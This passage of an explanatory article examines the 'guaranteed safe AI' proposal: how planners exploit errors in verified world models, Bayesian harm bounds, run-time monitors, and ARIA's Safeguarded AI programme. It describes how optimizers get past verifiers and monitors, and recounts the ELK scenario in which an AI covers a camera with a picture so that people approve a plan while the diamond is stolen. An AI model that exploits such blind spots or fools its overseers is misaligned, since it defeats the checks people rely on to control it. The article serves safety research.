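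A proof that covers every moment would have ruled out exploits that happen between checked moments, such as Cheney's soft robots sinking into the floor. With such a proof, a plan also can't pass because of a lucky run.

### A valid proof about the wrong building

Suppose the building manager who rejects routes over 100 m now also demands a proof that the parcel robot never gets stuck. A verifier can prove that the storeroom route meets both conditions, because the map omits the lock. The route through the glass passage meets both in the real building, but the verifier can't prove this because the map shows a wall there.

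Every step of the storeroom proof is valid, but it shows only that the route is good if the map is right about everything the proof uses. The search picked a route for which the map is wrong. If few plans really meet a specification, most of the provable ones may rest on errors like this, so a stricter specification can make a proof less reassuring. For example, the main corridor would also have a proof with a limit of 150 m, but lowering the limit to 100 m leaves only the storeroom route.

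Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a verifier can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. But the bound applies only if ε holds for the plan that the search selects, and the planner chose the storeroom route because the map was wrong about a door.

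This has already happened with verified software, though human attackers did the searching. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Proofs about software normally assume that memory keeps what a program stores in it.

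The proposal limits the planner's freedom by requiring a specification that a plan can satisfy completely, so the planner can stop at the first proof instead of pushing a score higher. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI could then only deliver that solution or decline, so it couldn't pick a provable plan that exploits a fault it knows about. This wouldn't help the parcel robot, because the storeroom route is the only provable one under 100 m.

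### Ranges instead of single predictions

In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that he likes formal verification but that many papers claim too much for it. Critics mainly doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. They argue that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, deliberately simplified cell's life.

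Ammann replies that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can predict a range instead of an exact value, for example that a temperature will stay below 50. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation* if the real outcome always lies within the range. A plan that is safe for every outcome in the range is then safe in reality, however hard the optimizer searched. The tightened AlphaEvolve checkers worked on the same principle.

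Somebody could mark every door on the parcel robot's map as possibly locked. The storeroom route would then lose its proof, but the main corridor would keep its proof if it has no doors. However, good plans lose their proofs too, and if the ranges of possibilities are wide enough, no useful plan has one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring a plan to be safe under each one. If that set includes suddenly stepping in front of the robot from behind a corner, the robot may never be allowed to move at a useful speed.

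In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Ammann's examples don't settle the matter. One is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, using three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. It can beat most people, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how inaccurate the springs can be. The robot is evidence that a rough simulator can train a good player, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove the range of a simulator's errors.

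Her other example concerns viruses. A verifier could compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This takes far less computation than simulating a body, and it is conservative, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it has to detect every pair that really binds, and someone trying to get a dangerous design approved would search for the pairs it misses. Docking programs, which calculate a similar kind of fit, make errors that can dominate their top-ranked results.

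### Keeping many hypotheses

Pessimistic planners penalize actions on which several models disagree, usually without a guarantee that any of the models is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proves limits on harm for a planner that assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses about the world and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive.

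The proof assumes that one hypothesis in the set is true. For any small number δ, such as 5%, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the probability assigned to the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its starting value, however much data arrives. This is because 1 divided by that probability does not rise on average when the true hypothesis generates the data. A positive quantity of this kind has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20.

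It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ largest value of (P(i) × harm(i)) / (δ × P₀)

where P(i) is the current probability of hypothesis i, harm(i) is the probability of harm according to it, and P₀ is the starting probability of the true hypothesis. If P₀ is 1% and δ is 5%, the divisor is 0.0005. When the largest product is one in a million, the chance of harm is at most 0.2%. But a single hypothesis with a current probability of 0.1% that predicts certain harm raises the limit to 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

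A second version shortlists every hypothesis whose current probability is at least α, where α is slightly less than δ × P₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always stays on the shortlist. The real chance of harm is then no greater than the highest chance under any hypothesis on the list.

Both limits hold for every possible action at once, so they remain valid whichever plan an optimizer chooses. This solves the problem of selection, provided the assumptions hold. If no map in the set shows the lock, the theorem doesn't apply. A developer can add more hypotheses to be safer, but then each starts with a smaller probability. If the true one starts at one in a million, the shortlist has to keep each hypothesis until its probability falls below about one in 20 million, and some far-fetched hypothesis on the list will probably predict harm from almost any plan.

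The developer also has to guess P₀ without knowing which hypothesis is true. Dalrymple and colleagues say the exact Bayesian calculation is usually impossible in practice, so they suggest approximating it, for instance with neural networks. An optimizer could then exploit errors in the approximation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### A monitor and a safe fallback

Supporters of the approach also want a run-time monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler, more cautious controller when the two differ. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier checks that the system will remain, for at least the next two steps, in a state from which the cautious controller can recover, so it doesn't have to prove that the whole plan is safe.

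Over such a short horizon, errors have little time to build up. The parcel robot would reach the locked door, detect that it didn't open, and return to the main corridor, losing only a few minutes. It could recover because trying a locked door does no damage. Other mistakes are harder to catch or undo. The endoscope lunged after 0.15 seconds, so a monitor would have had to react faster than that, and no one can take back a chemical released into a river. The verifier also uses the model to determine which states are recoverable. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the cautious controller may not be able to stop the robot.

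Hatfield-Dodds supports run-time monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee that holds only if the model is correct, because the monitor checks for errors in the model. But wherever the model is wrong, safety depends on the monitor and the fallback, so "guaranteed" is too strong a word.

He also objects that supporters point to narrow, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann accepts that the approach is narrow. She thinks it suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, and hopes that many narrow applications will together provide broad coverage.

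### When the camera image is right

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a failure in which all the predictions are correct, so a monitor that detects wrong predictions would miss it. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its world model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve plans whose predicted video shows the diamond in place. One plan puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and a thief then takes the real one. The model correctly predicts that the video will show a diamond, so people approve the plan.

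The error here is in the success check, which evaluates the image instead of the diamond. The world model predicts the video correctly, so the monitor has no error to detect, and an accurate held-out simulator would predict the same video. A more accurate world model doesn't fix this and might help the planner find subtler ways to tamper with the camera.

To predict the video, the model probably has to represent that a picture is covering the lens. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train a "reporter" that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training: one that reports what the model represents, and one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people can judge the situation correctly, and only those cases can supply reliable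 training answers. The three researchers found no training method that reliably produces the first kind of reporter.

A proof of safety therefore needs a specification about the diamond itself. A hand-written model has a named variable for the diamond's position, but nobody knows which internal numbers represent it in a learned video model. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that a definition of harm may have to refer to things nobody observes directly. One option they list uses neural networks to link human concepts to physical states, but a planner could exploit those networks' errors too.

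### Proving the wrong thing

A specification can also describe the wrong task. In a test called Planetarium, language models translate planning problems from plain English into PDDL, a formal language for stating the objects, the starting situation and the goal. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, a planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations, but only 24.8% matched the English text, so at least 73% of the solvable ones were wrong. A planner could still produce a plan for each of those and prove that it reaches the goal stated in the PDDL.

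GPT-4o dates from 2024 and translated the problems without seeing examples first, so current language models probably do better. Li and colleagues cite a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but the study did not establish how often those formal models had the right meaning.

People can also choose the wrong property to prove. The survey describes a collection of programs for industrial controllers, some of which were sabotaged so that they never finish running. The sabotaged programs would have counted as safe under the obvious safety rule for a valve, presumably because a program that hangs never sends the valve a forbidden command.

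Checking the resulting plan against the original instruction helps. In AutoTAMP, GPT-4 translated instructions into formal logic, and a motion planner turned the logic into a path. On one simulated task with strict geometric constraints, 42.7% of attempts succeeded, rising to 87.7% when a program corrected the syntax and GPT-4 compared each path with the instruction. Formal checks also work well for simple rules. RoboGuard translates safety rules into logic and revises plans that break them. When attackers tried to manipulate the robot's planner, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%.

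### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple launched the programme, and Ammann now directs it. Its aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. Nine teams were to work on methods for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

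The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a strand to develop specialized machine learning because Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon anyway. The strand's £18 million went to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

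Software is a good place to start because a model of a program can be almost identical to the program. Ammann points to an earlier American project in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a manned helicopter. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

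For physical systems, the results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on formal languages for world models, specifications and proofs, some of it finished. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with companies. ARIA's public account of the programme does not yet describe a case where people carried out an AI's plan for a physical process after a verifier certified it. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann hopes to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.
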